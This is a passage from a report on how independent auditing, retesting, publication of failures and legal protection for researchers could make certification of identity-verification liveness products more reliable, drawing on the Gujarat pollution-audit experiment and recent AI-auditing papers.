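A laboratory that fails too many products may lose clients to a more lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the same conflict of interest in Gujarat, India, where the state had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Some audits sold for about $200, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

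The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, compared with an average of about $480 under the old rules.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
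- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from about $700 for the worst quarter to $1,050 for the best half.

The colleges also rechecked a sample of factories audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' results with independent measurements.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
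| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories under the new rules also polluted less, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules. What firms reported therefore depended on their incentives as well as their honesty.

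The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that part. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory in total, based on several strong assumptions.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has a say. But 3ie, which supported the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state still hadn't introduced on-site rechecks. Gujarat's policy is therefore weaker than the one the experiment tested. Two other states considered similar reforms but made no changes.

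#### Do laboratories have the same problem?

A laboratory caught cheating could lose its accreditation, just as Gujarat could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The state also recertified auditors every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. None of these rules worked well, because the regulator barely looked at the reports. Accreditation protects buyers only if somebody checks the laboratory's results as well as its paperwork. There is no public sign that NVLAP secretly repeats tests on certified products.

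Still, identity laboratories are probably much more reliable than Gujarat's auditors were. There is no public evidence that any laboratory has invented a result. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and expect reputation to work better where there are few auditors. Mayhew reported that the number of laboratories is growing. This gives vendors more chance to shop around but may also make tests cheaper.

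In Gujarat, the suspicious sign was a cluster of readings just under the limit. The FIDO Alliance's published results for face verification show no such cluster, which is mildly reassuring. The highest overall rate of accepted fakes is 1.76%, and the limit is 4%. The same check is useless for iBeta's Level 1 because every product that passes scores exactly 0%.

A more realistic worry is effort. An evaluator on the last day of a 25-day test has little reason to try one more idea if success would upset the client. Nobody has to lie for a weakness to go unnoticed. Rechecks by a second laboratory would help here, especially if it used different fakes. Suppose each laboratory misses 20% of serious weaknesses. If their misses are independent, both miss 4%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is three times as high:

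0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built on the same model as the system it examines will probably share its blind spots. The paper also grades auditors by who controls them. A separate firm paid by the company it audits gets the second-highest grade. The top grade requires someone other than the audited company to appoint and pay the auditor.

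*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists possible sources of funding for audits of leading AI developers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy. An insurer that covered a bank's fraud losses would have good reason to hire a demanding tester, because it would want to know the true error rate. But a fund that set its fees too low would get superficial tests, and an assigned laboratory might not understand the product. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is so little evidence.

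The closest thing identity checking has to independently chosen testers is the US government's rally, where the organisers chose them. The rally exposed many more poor products than vendors' announcements do. But it also used different attacks and published results for products that did badly, so the choice of tester can't explain the whole difference.

### Should failures be public?

A vendor that fails a test can try to fix the fault, take the test again and publish only the pass. This is a good outcome if the fix works, but otherwise each new attempt gives the vendor another chance to pass by luck.

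Suppose there are 100 vendors. Twenty have good products, each with a 90% chance of passing any one test, and 80 have flawed products, each with a 20% chance. The vendors change nothing between attempts and stop once they pass.

| Attempts allowed | Good products that pass | Flawed products that pass | Share of passes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 47% |
| 3 | 20 | 39 | 66% |
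| 5 | 20 | 54 | 73% |

The proportion of vendors with a pass rises from 34% to 74%, although no product has improved. A bank that sees only the passes can't tell which row applies. iBeta limits retries, but a vendor could start again at another laboratory.

Some companies could also test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested this way before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but publishing only the best of many scores tends to inflate a model's ranking regardless of who points it out.

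An identity scheme could register each test before it starts and publish the result with the vendor's name. The FIDO Alliance already publishes error rates with vendors' names, but only for products that pass.

Publishing a failed test can show criminals where to attack. A scheme could reduce the danger by publishing the version, the date and the highest error rate, and withholding the kind of fake until the vendor had fixed the fault. Criminals would still learn which vendor was weak, which is a real drawback, but banks would learn it too. At present, a criminal who tries several products may know more than the banks do.

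Vendors might also refuse to take part if they were named, which is why the US liveness trials use aliases. But NIST names the developers in its face-matching evaluations and still gets plenty of entries. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that newcomers to NIST's evaluation of searches through large databases must now meet a minimum accuracy, which suggests that NIST isn't short of participants. Liveness vendors have more to lose, though, because poor liveness results, unlike poor matching scores, could show criminals which masks to buy.

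The worst vendors would be the most likely to opt out. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty factories were among those that didn't file. Publishing named results would therefore work best where vendors can't opt out, as with the tests the EU will require of qualified trust services.

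There is little evidence that publication itself uncovers weaknesses. Singh and colleagues showed that selective publication inflates scores, but that doesn't show that publication finds weaknesses. J-PAL describes a scheme that publicly rates factories from one to five stars in Maharashtra, another Indian state. Pilot results suggest that the regulator was more likely to send a rated factory a notice with legal force. If further results confirm this, publicity may at least make officials act on problems they already know about.

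### How often should someone test again?

Most identity certificates are based on a test of one version at one time. There are several ways to keep the evidence up to date, and each catches different problems.

| Approach | What it catches best | What it can miss | Example in identity checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly surveillance audit | Staff who no longer follow procedures | New fakes, unless the auditor tests them | Kantara's yearly reviews |
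| Retest on a fixed date | Attacks invented since the last test | Faults that come and go between tests | ETSI's two-year rule |
| Retest after an update | Faults the update introduced | New attacks on unchanged software | FIDO, for significant changes |
| Continuous testing | Sudden changes in behaviour | Attacks that need a person with a mask | No well-known certificate requires it |

Brundage and colleagues want to combine yearly or half-yearly reviews of management, extra reviews after major changes, and constant automatic checks on fast-changing software. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would suit a liveness certificate well, because it could lapse when the vendor retrained the detector, for example, without anyone having to decide whether the change was significant.

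Full retests after every update would be expensive. A Substantial evaluation for injection attacks takes 25 person-days. If a vendor updated its Android app, iPhone app and web page every month, retesting all three each time would take 900 person-days a year, or about four evaluators working full time. Testing all three once every two years would average 37.5 person-days a year.

Laboratories rarely publish prices for complete tests, so the cost of these days of testing is hard to estimate. Brundage and colleagues give very rough figures for audits of leading AI developers: $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. Auditing a liveness detector is a much smaller job, so these figures are a poor guide to what an identity vendor would pay.

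A laboratory could cut the cost of retesting by saving its attack videos and running them overnight against each new version of a system. This should work for injected video and for detectors that analyse stored pictures, but not for a mask in front of a real camera. The laboratory would have to keep the videos secret and add new ones, or vendors would train their detectors to recognise that collection.

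Banks could also measure errors while the system is in use. Burt (2026) reported in *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing* that an international committee has released a working draft of an updated standard for this kind of testing. Such tests should be good at finding honest people the system refuses, because those people complain. Successful impostors don't complain, so a bank would still have to test the system with its own fakes.

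The evidence favours testing against new attacks over repeating old ones. Firc and colleagues reported that old deepfake detectors do poorly on new deepfakes. There is, however, no well-documented public case of an update weakening a certified product. A scheme that could afford only one kind of retest should probably retest on a fixed date with new attacks.

Many factories in Gujarat are now tested continuously, by devices that send live pollution readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that a later trial there cut emissions by 20% to 30%. But it tested a market in pollution permits among factories that already had the devices, so it doesn't show whether continuous testing itself reduces emissions.

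### Who should be allowed to look?

Outside researchers have found weaknesses in identity products that official tests didn't cover, and some of that work carries legal risk. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, even for someone who only wants to report a fault. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. The government later included the reform in its National Security Bill, Computer Weekly reported. But Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

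Germany is having a similar argument. In *Zeit zu handeln*, the country's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, calls for legal changes and better treatment of volunteer researchers. Its white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), also covers trade secrets and copyright, so changing criminal law alone might leave researchers open to lawsuits. NCC Group, a security firm that campaigns for reform in Britain, names Belgium, Portugal and Malta as EU countries that are moving ahead with protection for researchers.

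In the United States, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. This is a policy, so a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. Companies can promise not to take legal action themselves, and in January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, published a standard promise for those whose AI systems outsiders test. The promise covers only the organisation that makes it, so if Ruth's bank adopted it, the bank's face-check vendor could still sue.

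More than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for similar protection in a 2024 open letter, according to Stanford HAI. The main objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, or an honest researcher could expose real customers' data. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only good-faith work that follows established practices. Even with a defence against hacking charges, researchers couldn't legally possess the forged licences they would need to test document checks properly.

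The major identity schemes don't appear to offer researchers legal protection. There also doesn't seem to be a study that compares how many flaws were found before and after a country introduced such protection. Published research shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses, but not how many more they would find with stronger legal protection. Protection also doesn't make vendors act. Most of the companies and websites that Lavermicocca and colleagues warned about weak age checks hadn't acknowledged the report by publication.

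#### Should vendors have to disclose weaknesses?

A duty to disclose would help if it required vendors to tell customers about serious weaknesses within a set time. FIDO-certified vendors already have to report known vulnerabilities to the FIDO Alliance, but not to customers. In October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details depend on later rules. A duty limited to incidents would probably not apply to a vendor whose product failed a private laboratory test if nobody had yet attacked a customer.

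Early disclosure can also help attackers, because a bank may need weeks to install a fix. A confidential warning to customers would be safer than a public one, though a vendor with thousands of customers would struggle to keep it secret for long.

#### What would auditors do with more access?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. Auditors at the lowest level work for a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can't detect when its practice differs from its documents. Auditors at the second level spend months gathering direct evidence and confirm that the system they examined is the one customers use. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

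Giving auditors this much access is risky for vendors, because a leaked model or source code would help anyone trying to fool the product. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the vendor's premises or on secured computers. Common Criteria evaluations and some code reviews already give testers inside information. The reviews of World's software found faults that no test with a fake eye would have revealed.

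There is less evidence for audits of whole systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on auditing how AI components fit together, found that more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that most lacked an external, independent auditor. The case for deeper access therefore rests mostly on reasoning and individual code reviews.

Confirming the version is the easiest part to adopt. The laboratory could record a digital fingerprint of the app it tested, and anyone with the right tools could compare it with the app on Ruth's phone. If the liveness detector runs on the vendor's server, an auditor would need access to the server to make that comparison.
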